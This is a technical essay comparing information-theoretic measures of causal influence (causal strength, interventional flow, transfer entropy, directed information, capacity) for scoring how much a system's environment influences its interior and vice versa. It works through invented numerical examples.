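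If a measure gives a set of arrows zero strength, the observed probabilities must still fit the diagram with those arrows erased. Otherwise, a zero would not show that the arrows can safely be left out. The average causal effect, a common measure of how much switching a cause from off to on changes an outcome's probability, fails this condition. Suppose the environment's coin decides whether a fair interior bit flips. Switching the coin leaves the next bit at 50%, so the average effect is zero, although the diagram needs the arrow from the coin to the next bit. Causal information gain, a newer measure, has the same problem. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) bases it on the drop in a variable's entropy when someone sets another variable, and setting the coin does not lower the entropy of the next bit.

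The second condition is that if the diagram contains only an arrow from F to G, the arrow's strength equals the mutual information I(F;G), because the arrow produces all the dependence between the two. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to channel capacity because mutual information reflects the changes in F that occur often.

Locality requires the strength to depend only on how G responds to its direct causes and on the joint probabilities of those causes. A wire that copies the weather into the viscera must therefore have the same strength whether clouds or a random number generator produced the weather, as long as the weather has the same joint probabilities with the system's state.

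The fourth postulate requires the arrow's strength to be at least I(F;G|K), because the arrow is the only reason for any dependence between F and G that remains once K is known. Ay and Polani's flow falls below this bound in the burglar's case.

Finally, if a set of arrows has zero strength, every subset must too, because anyone who can erase all of the arrows can also erase some of them. Janzing and colleagues call this heredity. The reverse isn't true, since a set can be strong even if each of its arrows has zero strength.

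### What goes into the open end

Janzing and colleagues picture each arrow as a physical wire that carries the full state of its source. Someone cuts the wire from F to G and has to feed the open end with something. They feed it random values of F, drawn at the frequencies with which F normally takes them. Those frequencies are all that a person at the wire can observe, while a draw that depended on K would require access to other parts of the system. After the cut, the probability of G is

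p_cut(g | k) = Σ p(f′) p(g | f′, k)

where the sum runs over the values f′ of the source. The strength is then

C(F→G) = Σ p(f,k) Σ p(g | f,k) log₂ [ p(g | f,k) / p_cut(g | k) ]

Cutting the wire changes only the mechanism of G, so every other mechanism cancels out of the relative entropy between the distributions before and after the cut.

Their illustration is a vaccine that works poorly in the elderly, who are also the keenest to get it. Cutting the arrow from a patient's decision to infection is like handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes. To put numbers on this, suppose that half the patients are old:

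| Group | Get the vaccine | Infected if vaccinated | Infected if not | Infected overall | Infected if doses go out at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 20% | 10% | 50% | 42% | 30% |
| Old | 80% | 40% | 50% | 42% | 45% |

The causal strength is 0.071 bits, the average relative entropy between each patient's actual risk, given their age and decision, and the risk in the last column for their age.

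### Ignoring an arrow and cutting it

An analyst who ignored the vaccine would predict infection from age alone and give both groups a risk of 42%. The average relative entropy between the actual risks and this forecast is the conditional mutual information between vaccination and infection given age, which is 0.046 bits. Ignoring an arrow changes only the analyst's prediction, whereas cutting it breaks the link between age and vaccination, which moves doses from the old to the young and changes how many people fall ill.

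The relation between the two numbers is general. For any values of f, g and k,

log₂ [ p(g|f,k) / p_cut(g|k) ] = log₂ [ p(g|f,k) / p(g|k) ] + log₂ [ p(g|k) / p_cut(g|k) ]

because p(g|k) cancels. The average of the left side is the strength, and the average of the first term on the right is the conditional mutual information. The last term averages to a relative entropy, so

C(F→G) = I(F;G|K) + Σ p(k) D( p(G|k) ‖ p_cut(G|k) )

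The correction is a relative entropy, which is never negative, so the strength never falls below the conditional mutual information. If F and K are independent, the values fed into the open end have the same distribution as F given any k, so p_cut(g|k) equals p(g|k) and the correction is zero. In the vaccine example, the correction is 0.025 bits, and it is nonzero only because age influences who gets the vaccine.

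At the other extreme, F is an exact copy of K, so the conditional mutual information is zero and the correction makes up the whole strength. Calculating the correction requires knowing how G would respond to combinations of F and K that never occur. Ay and Polani's flow has the same requirement.

### The arrows from outside to inside

For the inward score, the source is Eₜ, the target is the next inner block Xₜ₊₁, and Sₜ contains all the other direct causes. Let r(x′|s) = Σ p(e′) T(x′ | s,e′) be the forecast after the cut. The inward strength is

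Σ p(s,e) Σ T(x′ | s,e) log₂ [ T(x′ | s,e) / r(x′ | s) ]

The outward strength cuts the arrows from Vₜ to the next perceptions and environment:

Σ p(v,a,p,e) Σ T(y′ | v,a,p,e) log₂ [ T(y′ | v,a,p,e) / Σ p(v′) T(y′ | v′,a,p,e) ]

The function r takes only the system's own state, so it is one of Critch's decision rules. r describes a system that responds to its environment as though the environment were a random draw. Inward strength is the error of r, and infiltration is the error of the best possible rule, so the correction term measures how much worse r is than the best rule.

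The inward strength compares the same two forecasts as Ay and Polani's flow, but it weights each pair of system state and environment state by p(s,e), the frequency with which the pair actually occurs, instead of p(s)p(e). For a wire that perfectly copies a fair bit, the weights make no difference and both measures give 1 bit, even if the system already has the information. In the mutual-copying world both equal 1 − h(e).

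Correlation between the two sides does not hide a linear influence either. In the Gaussian example Gₙ₊₁ = aGₙ + bFₙ + noise, an independent draw adds the source's full variance to the forecast after the cut, and the strength is

½ log₂ (1 + b²/σ²)

The causal strength does not depend on the correlation ρ, which suppressed the transfer entropy. With b and σ both equal to 1, it is 0.5 bits for every ρ.

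The burglar's strength is 0.038 bits per tick, almost four times the infiltration. While the door is open, the burglar sends a 1 half the time, whereas a random draw from the environment's usual states would deliver a 1 only once in 200 ticks. The relative entropy at an open door is therefore 3.8 bits, although only one bit goes through. It can exceed one bit because it measures how different the interior would be without the burglar's timing. The measure is bounded because the forecast r gives each outcome at least p(e) times its actual probability. With one source and one target block, the strength is at most H(E), which is 0.045 bits here.

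Like the other scores, causal strength is an average over the world distribution. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) points out that it depends only on the probabilistic model, so it doesn't reflect how much influence occurred in a particular run. If the same probabilities govern two houses, they have the same score even if the burglar visited one and happened to skip the other.

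Because causal strength uses the marginal distribution of the source, it also misses scheduled events. If a toxin arrives at tick 5 in every possible history, the environment has only one possible state at that tick, so the open end receives the toxin too and the strength is zero. Feeding the open end from the environment's long-run distribution would avoid this. If the toxin is present at one tick in a thousand and always flips a bit in the viscera, the strength at tick 5 would then be about 10 bits. Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brief, recurring events in brain recordings. Shao, Logothetis and Besserve (2022), in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events*, report limitations of both transfer entropy and a time-series form of causal strength for such events, and propose a relative version of causal strength.

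A strength of zero can also be less conclusive than a flow of zero. Suppose a person sleeps half the time. At night the environment is always quiet, and a bit in the sleeper's brain takes a random value. One kind of whisper would set the bit to 1 and another would set it to 0, but whispers occur only in the daytime, when the person ignores them. Both kinds are equally common, so feeding random environments to the sleeper leaves the bit random, and the strength is 0. The flow is 0.25 bits, because it compares the outcomes of the two whispers separately.

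Janzing and colleagues also relate their measure to control. For a given k, F perfectly controls G if F determines G and changing F can produce every state of G. When F and K are independent, the strength is H(G|K) − H(G|F,K). The first term grows with the range of states that F can bring about, and the second is the variation in G that remains once F is set. Inward strength is therefore high when outsiders can put the interior into many states and do so precisely.

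### Estimating strength by shuffling

Counting frequencies is impractical when the variables are continuous or numerous. Janzing and colleagues instead fit a structural model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. For the inward score, the steps are as follows.

1. Fit an equation for the next inner block as a function of Sₜ, Eₜ and noise, and use it to work out the value of the noise in each record.
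2. Split the records into two halves and leave one half alone.
3. In the other half, shuffle the column of environment states at random, so that each record gets the environment of some other record.
4. Recompute the next inner block from the shuffled environment, the original Sₜ and the original noise.
5. Estimate the relative entropy between the untouched half and the recomputed half.

Shuffling the environment states keeps the frequency of each state but destroys its correlation with the system, as cutting the arrow does. The last step is to measure how far each untouched record is from its nearest neighbours in its own half and in the recomputed half. The relative entropy is large if recomputed records are scarce where untouched ones cluster. With only one long recording, the analyst has to assume that the system's statistics stay the same over time and treat widely separated stretches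 as separate samples.

The fitted equation predicts a response for combinations of S and E that never occurred, and the data can't be used to test those predictions. If the interior reacts linearly in the observed range but differently elsewhere, a linear model will give a precise but wrong strength.

Janzing and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with randomly chosen coefficients, using 1,000 samples for each. The estimates were noticeably biased for some arrows, but accuracy did not get significantly worse as they added variables. They then simulated the Gaussian version of mutual copying, repeatedly halving the noise ε from 1/2 to 1/1024. Over this range, the true strength of each influence, log₂(1/ε), rises from 1 bit to 10 bits, but the transfer entropy rises only from 0.40 to 0.50 bits. It stays near half a bit because predicting a series from its own past alone gives about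 twice the error variance of predicting it with the other series known too, and a factor of two in variance corresponds to half a bit.

The estimated strength had large errors at low noise, once ε reached 1/64, in recordings of both 5,000 and 50,000 steps. Janzing and colleagues think this is because, as the noise vanishes, the actual pairs of values collapse onto a line while the pairs after the cut remain spread over a plane, so the true relative entropy goes to infinity. The estimate is therefore least reliable when outside control of the interior is tightest. It is still useful as an alarm, since half a bit and several bits call for different responses, but its exact value is not very reliable.

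### Redundant wires, copies and a set weaker than its member

When several arrows cross a boundary, the strength of the set need not equal the sum of the individual strengths. In one of Janzing and colleagues' examples, an encoder copies a fair random bit onto an odd number of wires, and a decoder takes the majority value. With three wires, cutting any one has no effect because the other two still form a majority, so each arrow alone has strength 0. Cutting two gives a strength of 0.42 bits, since the random inputs that replace them both differ from the remaining wire a quarter of the time, which flips the output. Cutting all three gives 1 bit.

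If we test the membrane one channel at a time, each of these wires scores 0 and the membrane passes, even though the environment determines a bit of the interior at every tick. Conditional mutual information has the same defect if we apply it wire by wire. To detect a redundant attack, we have to cut every arrow from the environment at once.

Copies cause the opposite problem. If one fair bit is copied to n targets, the n arrows together have a strength of n bits. A probe that reads one bit from the viscera and writes it to a thousand cells of the environment therefore scores 1,000 bits, while Critch's exfiltration score is at most 1 bit. The score is so high because each cut arrow is fed its own random draw. After the cut, the cells are a thousand independent coin tosses, which all match the viscera's bit with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

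A theorem shows that the strengths of arrows with different targets add up. Each of Critch's four parts has exactly one forbidden arrow pointing into it, so the strength of all four arrows together is the sum of their separate strengths. This sum counts a bit twice if it enters both the viscera and the actions. The number of places a leaked secret reaches may well matter to its owner, but it differs from how much of the secret leaked.

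A set of arrows can also be weaker than one of its members, as in an example that Janzing and colleagues credit to Bastian Steudel. Adapted to a boundary, the example has two cells in the environment that always hold the same value, which is 0 nine times in ten. The viscera record whether the cells differ, so they always record "no". Cutting the arrow from one cell gives a strength of 0.47 bits, and cutting both arrows gives 0.29. Either way, the viscera record a false mismatch in 18% of ticks. With one arrow cut, however, false mismatches occur 90% of the time when the intact cell shows its rare value, and concentrating the errors this way makes the relative entropy larger. Janzing and colleagues prove that a larger set is at least as strong as a smaller one pointing at the same target, under one condition. The sources of the smaller set must be independent of one another and of the target's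 other causes, which parts of an environment rarely are.

### How the environment is divided

We could equally well treat the two matching cells as a single variable with two states, "both 0" and "both 1". The open end then always receives a matching pair, so the record is still always "no" and the strength is 0. The same world has an inward strength of 0, 0.29 or 0.47 bits, depending on whether we cut one arrow from a combined cell, two arrows from separate cells, or only one of those two.

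Janzing and colleagues feed separate wires independently because they imagine an attacker at each wire who cannot coordinate with the others. An earlier measure by Nihat Ay and David Krakauer keeps the correlations between the open ends, which attackers could do if they communicated. On the two matching cells, Ay and Krakauer's measure gives 0 for both wires together and 0.47 for either one alone, which violates heredity. The two measures agree whenever only one arrow is cut.

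For a boundary, the simplest choice is to treat the environment as a single source and the inner block as a single target, as Critch does. The three redundant wires then score 1 bit, and so does a bit that enters both the viscera and the actions. The drawback is that the two matching cells score 0, even though tampering with just one of them would change what the viscera record. An engineer worried about a fault in a single cell should divide the environment into cells and report the division along with the score.

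The dependence on how one divides the world supports an older doubt about measuring causal strength. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems* (2015) notes that detecting a causal link is more or less a yes-or-no question, but its strength is much harder to define universally. It cites Smirnov, who questioned the goal of measuring a "causal coupling strength" and preferred to ask how a coupling affects a system's dynamics. Janzing and colleagues partly concede this, writing that the right measure may depend strongly on its purpose.

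### What the viscera generate and what they relay

Causal strength doesn't depend on where the source got its information. A probe that copies the viscera's bit scores 1 bit whether the viscera produced that bit or read it from the sensor. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, which Janzing wrote with other colleagues, separates the two cases by defining a variable's intrinsic causal contribution as the part of its influence that it did not inherit from its own causes. PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, a page in the documentation of a causal-inference software library, explains this with three trains. Train C waits for Train B, which waits for Train A. If B is late only because A was, C's delay counts towards A, and B is responsible only for the delay it adds itself.

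The calculation starts from a structural model in which every variable is a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. Substituting these functions into one another expresses the target in terms of the noise alone. A variable's contribution is how much learning its noise reduces uncertainty about the target, given the noise of the variables before it. An experimenter can give this contribution a causal meaning by redrawing the variable's noise while letting the variable respond to its causes as usual. This intervention leaves the observed joint probabilities unchanged, whereas Ay and Polani's intervention overrides the variable's usual causes.

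For example, suppose the sensor picks up a fair coin toss in the environment, the viscera copy the sensor with an error one time in ten, and a probe in the environment copies the viscera. The viscera's noise is whether a copying error occurs. If we learn the toss first, our uncertainty about the probe falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and learning about the error removes the rest. If we learn about the error first, our uncertainty stays at 1 bit, so the error contributes nothing and the toss contributes the whole bit. The 2024 version of the paper removes this dependence on order by averaging over orders with the Shapley value, and shows that in linear systems the result is a simple division of the target's variance. In the probe example, the environment gets 0.77 bits and the viscera 0.23. The causal strength of the arrow from the viscera to the probe is 1 bit. It would still be 1 bit if the viscera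 copied the sensor perfectly, but their intrinsic contribution would then be 0.

Applied to exfiltration, the intrinsic contribution would measure how much of the escaping information originated inside the agent. This would help show whether a system's own random choices are leaking out, but it is a poor measure of secrecy. If a customer exactly memorises a password sent by their bank, a device that reads the password from the customer's brain would score zero because the password came from outside, even though the device has stolen it.

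Deterministic systems create a further difficulty, because a variable without noise contributes nothing. In a program with no random choices, the measure attributes everything to the inputs and the initial state, however much computation happens in between. If someone stole a proof that the program had worked out and stored in memory, every step that produced the proof would have an intrinsic contribution of 0. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to the input features of neural networks and relates it to Sobol' indices, which divide the variance of a function's output among its inputs. The measure is better suited to attribution among inputs than to exfiltration, where the cut from V to (P, E) measures the crossing itself.

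## The four measures on the same crossing

Transfer entropy, interventional flow and causal strength all score a single crossing, from the environment's present state E into the next inner block X while the system is in state S, by comparing a forecast of X that uses E with one that leaves it out. They differ in how they build the forecast without E and in how heavily they weight each combination of S and E. Except where a source is named, the comparison and the numbers below are this report's own calculations on invented worlds.

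### One formula for the crossing

Let T(x′|s,e) be the true transition rule and R(x′|s) a reference rule that has forgotten E. Every one-step score then has the form

Σ w(s,e) Σ T(x′|s,e) log₂ [ T(x′|s,e) / R(x′|s) ]

where w(s,e) is the weight given to each pair of states and the inner sum runs over x′. The reference rule is the true rule averaged over substitute environments e′:

R(x′|s) = Σ m(e′) T(x′|s,e′)

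Choosing w and m fixes the score.

| Score | Pairs weighted by w | Substitute environments drawn from m |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, one step | p(s,e) | p(e′) given s |
| Interventional flow | p(s)p(e) | p(e′) |
| Causal strength | p(s,e) | p(e′) |
| Directed information, one tick's term | p(s≤ₜ, eₜ) | p(e′) given the whole record s≤ₜ |

The first row repeats the earlier result that infiltration is the average relative entropy between T and the forecast q(x′|s), which is T averaged over the environments that occur with s.

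On this crossing, p(e|do(s)) equals p(e), so the flow uses p(e) in both its weights and its reference. Causal strength uses the same reference, the rule r(x′|s) that remains after cutting the arrow, but it weights each pair (s, e) by how often the pair actually occurs.

Each term of the directed information is a full-history transfer entropy, so its reference averages over the environments that fit the system's whole record. Amblard and Michel write the sum of these terms over all ticks as the average of a single log ratio for the entire run. Here that ratio is the product of the numerators divided by the product of the references.

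*Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (Rahimzamani and Kannan, 2017) proposes a family of measures that includes some of those in this table. The analyst picks a distribution for the source and the background, keeps the true transition rule, and calculates the conditional mutual information that results. Picking p(s,e) gives transfer entropy, and p(s)p(e) gives the flow for this crossing. Causal strength is not in the family because it uses one of these distributions for its weights and the other for its reference.

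*Direct and Indirect Effects* describes information flow as centred on nodes and causal strength as centred on edges. On a single crossing, the two differ only in their weights. That difference helps explain a warning in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, where Lizier and Prokopenko calculated a log ratio for every cell and time step of their automata. They cautioned that the average of this ratio over the observed run is not the information flow. According to the table, that average is the causal strength of the arrow from the neighbouring cell.

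### Which scores have a fixed order

If S and E are independent, p(e′|s) equals p(e′) and p(s,e) equals p(s)p(e), so all three one-step scores are equal.

If S and E are correlated, causal strength equals transfer entropy plus the correction term of Janzing and colleagues, so it is still at least as large as transfer entropy. Each term of the directed information is at most the one-step transfer entropy.

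Causal information flow has no fixed place in this order. It uses the same reference rule as causal strength but weights the pairs differently, and it differs from transfer entropy in both the rule and the weighting. The gate below gives cases where it ranks higher or lower.

The four measures differ in size, but a 0 in one can imply a 0 in another. If the flow is 0, T is the same for every environment that could be paired with a given s, including those that do occur with it, so the strength is also 0. A strength of 0 implies a transfer entropy of 0, which in turn implies that the directed information's term is 0. None of these implications holds in reverse. A positive transfer entropy calculated from a complete record therefore implies that the strength and the flow are positive, but both can also be positive when the transfer entropy is 0.

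### The mirror

Suppose, as in the slow-weather wire example, that the environment holds one fair bit and a wire copies it into the viscera at every tick. Here the bit changes slightly less often, keeping its value in 19 ticks out of 20. The actions and perceptions never change. The viscera always hold the environment's previous bit, so S matches E 95% of the time.

The next inner state equals E, so T gives it probability 1. The log ratio in each situation is therefore log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the reference rule gave to the inner state that occurred.

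| Situation | How often it occurs | Log ratio against q | Log ratio against r |
|---|---|---|---|
| S matches E | 95% | log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 |
| S differs from E | 5% | log₂(1/0.05) = 4.322 | log₂(1/0.5) = 1 |

The transfer entropy is 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits. Three quarters of it comes from the 5% of ticks when the weather has just changed. Causal strength applies the same weights to the last column, which gives 1 bit. The flow weights the two rows equally and is also 1 bit.

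The environment's bit depends on the past only through its previous value, which the viscera already hold, so a longer record of the system doesn't improve the forecast. The directed information therefore grows by 0.286 bits per tick, to 28.6 bits after 100 ticks. The flows add up to 100 bits over the same period.

### The gate

In the gate, the next inner state copies E if E equals S, and is set by a fair coin toss if they differ. In practice E always equals S, because a single fair toss set both at the start and neither has changed since.

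The observed forecast q assigns probability 1 to the next state being S, and it is always right. The reference r draws the environment without regard to S. Half of those draws match S, and the next state is then certain to be S. For the other half, the next state is decided by a fair coin toss, so r assigns probability 3/4 to S and 1/4 to the other value.

| Situation | How often it occurs | How often under independent draws | Relative entropy to q | Relative entropy to r |
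|---|---|---|---|---|
| S matches E | 100% | 50% | 0 | log₂(4/3) = 0.415 |
| S differs from E | 0% | 50% | infinite | ½ log₂(2/3) + ½ log₂ 2 = 0.208 |

The transfer entropy is 0, and so is the directed information for a run of any length. The causal strength is 0.415 bits. The causal information flow is the average of 0.415 and 0.208 bits, which is 0.311 bits. Ay and Polani calculated the same value, ¾ log₂(4/3), for an equivalent gate.

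None of the measures pairs the independent weights with the observed forecast, because that combination would count situations that have zero probability under q. A single such situation makes the score infinite, as in the infinite entry.

If S matches E more or less often, while both bits stay fair and the gate's rule stays the same, two of the scores change and the third does not. If the match rate is m and h is the entropy of a bit, as before, the transfer entropy is h((1+m)/2) − (1−m), and the strength is 0.415m + 0.208(1−m).

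| S matches E | Transfer entropy | Flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.311 | 0.208 |
| 25% | 0.204 | 0.311 | 0.259 |
| 50% | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| 60% | 0.322 | 0.311 | 0.332 |
| 95% | 0.119 | 0.311 | 0.405 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.311 | 0.415 |

At a match rate of 50%, the two bits are independent and the scores agree. The strength is less than the flow at lower match rates and greater at higher ones. The transfer entropy is usually the lowest of the three, but at 60% it is slightly above the flow. A match rate of 60% raises the transfer entropy because the gate lets E through more often while E is still fairly uncertain.

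### Why an adapted system looks closed

The transfer entropy cannot exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty about the environment that remains once we know the system's state. This limit doesn't depend on how the environment acts on the interior. In the mirror it is 0.286 bits, and the wire reaches it. If the viscera matched the environment 99% of the time, the limit would be 0.081 bits, and at 99.9% it would be 0.011 bits.

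Anything that makes the inside resemble the outside, including accurate perception, lowers the ceiling on the infiltration score. An animal with accurate senses, or an organism that has settled into its surroundings, will therefore tend to score low whether or not its boundary is intact. In the mirror example, the breach itself produces the resemblance, so the score doesn't reveal it. Inspecting the boundary could reveal the breach, as could disturbing one side and watching the other for a response.

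Rahimzamani and Kannan ran into a version of this when they used conditional mutual information to infer which genes influence which. Their results got worse as they collected more time points. The longer records came from a system approaching equilibrium, where expression levels hardly change, so the added data diluted the informative part. They reproduced the effect by adding up to 20,000 records in which every variable was zero to 1,000 artificial samples of linked variables. The conditional mutual information fell towards zero, while the same quantity calculated for uniformly distributed inputs stayed the same.

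*Direct and Indirect Effects* argues that neither flow nor strength answers a concise causal question, but I think one can state the questions fairly plainly for this crossing. The flow is the number of bits about an experimenter's random choice of environment that would appear inside the system. The strength is how much one would lose by predicting the system as if its environment arrived at random. Transfer entropy is how much one would lose by leaving the environment out of an otherwise optimal forecast. In the mirror, 1 bit is the correct answer to the first two questions and 0.286 bits is the correct answer to the third, so the numbers do not contradict each other.

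### What data each score needs

A natural record is data collected while the world runs undisturbed. In the randomised trial described for causal information flow, an experimenter sets only the environment's state, at random and at its usual frequencies.

| Score | Natural record | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | S, E and next X | not needed |
| Directed information | whole histories of S and E, and next X | not needed |
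| Interventional flow | only the frequencies of E | S, E and next X |
| Causal strength | S, E and next X | S and next X |

The last row follows from the common formula. In the trial, E is independent of S, so the best forecast of X from S alone is r. An analyst can take r from the trial and the rest from the natural record, and the trial doesn't have to record which environments the experimenter chose.

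The difference between causal strength and transfer entropy is even easier to measure. It is the average relative entropy between q and r, which are both forecasts from S alone, so an analyst can estimate it without any record of the environment. This takes a comparison of how the system behaves when undisturbed and when someone shuffles its surroundings. The difference is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits in the mirror and the full 0.415 bits in the gate.

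If the transition rule is known in advance, as it can be for a program, it can replace the trial. Otherwise the trial is an idealisation, because Critch's E is everything outside the system. A real experimenter can randomise a few features of the surroundings, and the result covers only those features.

### Whether passive records can tell the scores apart

Natural records can be enough to tell the mirror from the gate if every pair of s and e that could be drawn independently also occurs in them. In the mirror, a mismatch turns up in 5% of records, so about 60 records give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a mismatch, the mirror always copies the environment and the gate does so half the time. The gate would therefore copy the environment at five mismatches out of five with a probability of about 3%, and it takes about 100 records to see five mismatches.

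Calculating the flow from such records means reweighting them, so the result depends heavily on a few records. Each mismatch in the mirror gets a weight of 10 and each match a weight of about 0.53, so in 1,000 records the 50 mismatches carry half the total weight. If the match rate were 99.9%, a single mismatch would carry half.

For continuous variables, Rahimzamani and Kannan give a method that reweights each record and then counts its nearest neighbours. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if, among other conditions, the observed density of the inputs stays within constant factors of the density the analyst chose. In one test with inputs heavily skewed towards zero, the estimates from 20,000 samples were still close to the true value. The chosen density was uniform in all their tests, so they did not try the version that corresponds to the flow.

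If S and E always match, no quantity of records helps. Consider three worlds in which one fair toss sets S and E and every later state repeats it:

| Rule for the next inner state | Transfer entropy | Flow | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies E if E equals S, otherwise random | 0 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| Copies E | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These worlds produce identical records. Ay and Polani show this with their versions of the last two, which have the same joint distribution but flows of 0.31 and 1 bit. Other rules give values in between. If the next inner state equals S with probability u whenever E differs from S, the strength is log₂(2/(1+u)), which takes every value from 0 to 1 as u varies, and the flow covers the same range. The records determine the transfer entropy exactly, but they don't narrow the strength or the flow beyond the limits that one bit already imposes.

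The difficulty grows with the size of the system. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how many extra bits it takes to describe the effects of interventions once the observed probabilities are known. Emadi constructs systems of n binary variables that all share one observed distribution, whose description does not lengthen as n grows. Yet describing the effects of setting single variables can take a number of extra bits proportional to n², both in the worst case and, with high probability, when the hidden parameters are chosen at random. If each variable has at most d direct causes and the system is built from a fixed set of mechanisms, the gap grows no faster than nd log(en/d) + n log n, where e is the base of natural logarithms. For a boundary, this means that when each part has few direct causes, there are fewer ways for the outside to influence the inside without the influence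 appearing in the observed probabilities.

Even where every pair occurs, the analyst needs a causal graph as well as the joint distribution, as *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) stresses. Critch's definition provides the graph, but only for a complete record. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) covers cases where an unrecorded common cause affects both a treatment and its outcome. It puts an upper limit on the divergence between the observed and interventional distributions and uses that limit to derive an interval for the causal effect. An observer of a real boundary could likewise report the flow as a range.

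Hidden causes can also distort transfer entropy, so *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* treats one-way information transfer as necessary but not sufficient for a causal link. A positive transfer entropy therefore proves a crossing only if the record includes every relevant cause.

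## Scoring influence inward and influence outward

The formulas for infiltration and exfiltration are mirror images, but they serve different purposes. Someone guarding a system against infiltration wants to know whether outsiders can change its interior, including in ways nobody has tried yet. For exfiltration, the concern is usually what outsiders have learned, and they may learn nothing from a bit that leaves the system.

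### Boundaries in an empty world

Critch computes infiltration as an average over φ, the probabilities of the world's possible histories, but his definition does not say which φ to use. For that reason, one researcher gave up a plan to use this score to find boundaries in simulated worlds. The test case was Lenia, a simulated world of smooth patterns, some of which (gliders) travel while keeping their shape. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it would survive many encounters, such as a collision with a bullet. If φ covers only histories in which a glider drifts through empty space, many divisions of the world into an inside and an outside will have low infiltration and exfiltration merely because hardly anything varies.

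For example, suppose we draw the boundary down the middle of the glider and count the left half as the system. The next shape of the left half depends on the right half. But if the left half's present shape reveals the right half's present shape in every history that φ contains, knowing the environment doesn't improve the forecast, and the infiltration is 0.

The researcher proposed deriving φ from the world's stable mechanisms. If the world contains a gun that fires in random directions, φ should include histories in which the glider dodges bullets. It should give little weight to histories in which a precisely arranged start makes everything turn into noise, because no mechanism would produce that start. An experimenter could also use a causal model of the mechanisms to choose which interventions to try. The researcher conceded that Critch's definition is already causal in a weak sense,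 since φ covers complete histories, which include everything that nature does to the system.

Intervention removes some accidental boundaries. If the glider can start in several places and directions, Ay and Polani's flow pairs its left half with right halves from other histories. The left half's next shape then depends on which right half it is paired with, so the flow is positive. But flow and causal strength sample environment states at their usual frequencies, so a glider that a single bullet would destroy still scores 0 for bullets if φ contains none, just as the cell scores 0 for a toxin that never appears. Detecting that weakness requires a list of what the world's mechanisms can produce.

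### An attack that almost never comes

Suppose the interior holds one bit. At each tick, the environment attacks with probability 1/1000, which forces the bit to 0. Otherwise the bit is a fresh fair coin toss.

The bit is 1 with probability 0.4995, so its entropy is almost exactly 1 bit. Once we know whether an attack is under way, its entropy is 0 during an attack and 1 bit otherwise, which averages 0.999 bits. The infiltration is the difference between the two entropies, about 0.001 bits. The system's present state carries no information about the next attack, so the flow and the causal strength are also 0.001 bits, and directed information grows by the same amount per tick. All four measures are nearly 0, although the outside controls the bit completely whenever it attacks.

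| Share of ticks with an attack | All four measures, per tick | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.322 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| 10% | 0.093 | 0.322 |
| 60% | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.322 |

If attacks never occur, all four measures are 0, and no correction for the correlation between inside and outside can change that. They are also 0 if an attack comes at every tick. The interior is then stuck at 0, but the environment never varies, so knowing its state does not improve the forecast.

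### Capacity as a worst case

The last column stays the same because capacity does not depend on how often attacks occur. For a system in state s, the capacity of the crossing is

C(s) = max over m of Σ m(e) D( T(x′|s,e) ‖ Σ m(e′) T(x′|s,e′) )

where m is any probability distribution over environment states. In other words, one keeps the transition rule and picks the mixture of environments that would deliver the most information. Here the best mixture attacks 60% of the time, which gives h(0.2) − 0.4 = 0.322 bits.

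In terms of Critch's decision rules, infiltration is the smallest average error of any rule that leaves out the environment, and the capacity C(s) is the smallest worst-case error of any such rule in state s. The mixture of environment states that maximizes the information produces a forecast whose error never exceeds C(s). If the error, measured by relative entropy, were greater than C(s) for some environment state, giving that state slightly more weight would increase the information, which is already at its maximum. Any other forecast has an average error of at least C(s) under the same mixture, so its error must reach C(s) for at least one environment state.

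In the rare-attack example, a defender who treats the bit as a fair coin has no error on quiet ticks and an error of 1 bit during an attack. The forecast with the smallest worst-case error gives an 80% probability to the value 0, and its error is 0.322 bits in both cases.

The capacity at the system's worst state is an upper limit on infiltration and on the flow, but not on causal strength. The gate that copies E when E equals S, and otherwise tosses a coin, has the same capacity of 0.322 bits. Its transfer entropy peaks at that value, but its causal strength reaches 0.415 bits. Causal strength can exceed the capacity because it compares what actually happens with a forecast that need not be a good one.

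Capacity counts how many effects outsiders can reliably tell apart, regardless of harm. If an interior bit always shows "alive" unless a toxin switches it to "dead", the capacity is 1 bit, the same as for a wire that harmlessly toggles a pixel. Taking the worst state also gives a door that opens at one tick in a hundred the same score as one that is always open. Averaging C(s) over the system's usual states gives the doors 0.01 bits and 1 bit, but the score then depends on φ again.

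### Empowerment and its mirror

Researchers on artificial agents already use capacity to score influence. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measured how much information an organism could imprint on its environment through its actuators and recover through its sensors. The name for this quantity is empowerment, and for a sequence of n actions starting from state s it is

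max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ ; sensor state after n steps | s)

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment* that empowerment measures an agent's ability to change the future, whether or not the agent uses that ability. For example, owning a corkscrew increases a person's options even if there is no bottle to open. They equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, because nothing the agent does makes a difference that it can perceive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes empowerment as the maximal potential causal flow from actuators to later sensors, which connects it to Ay and Polani's measure.

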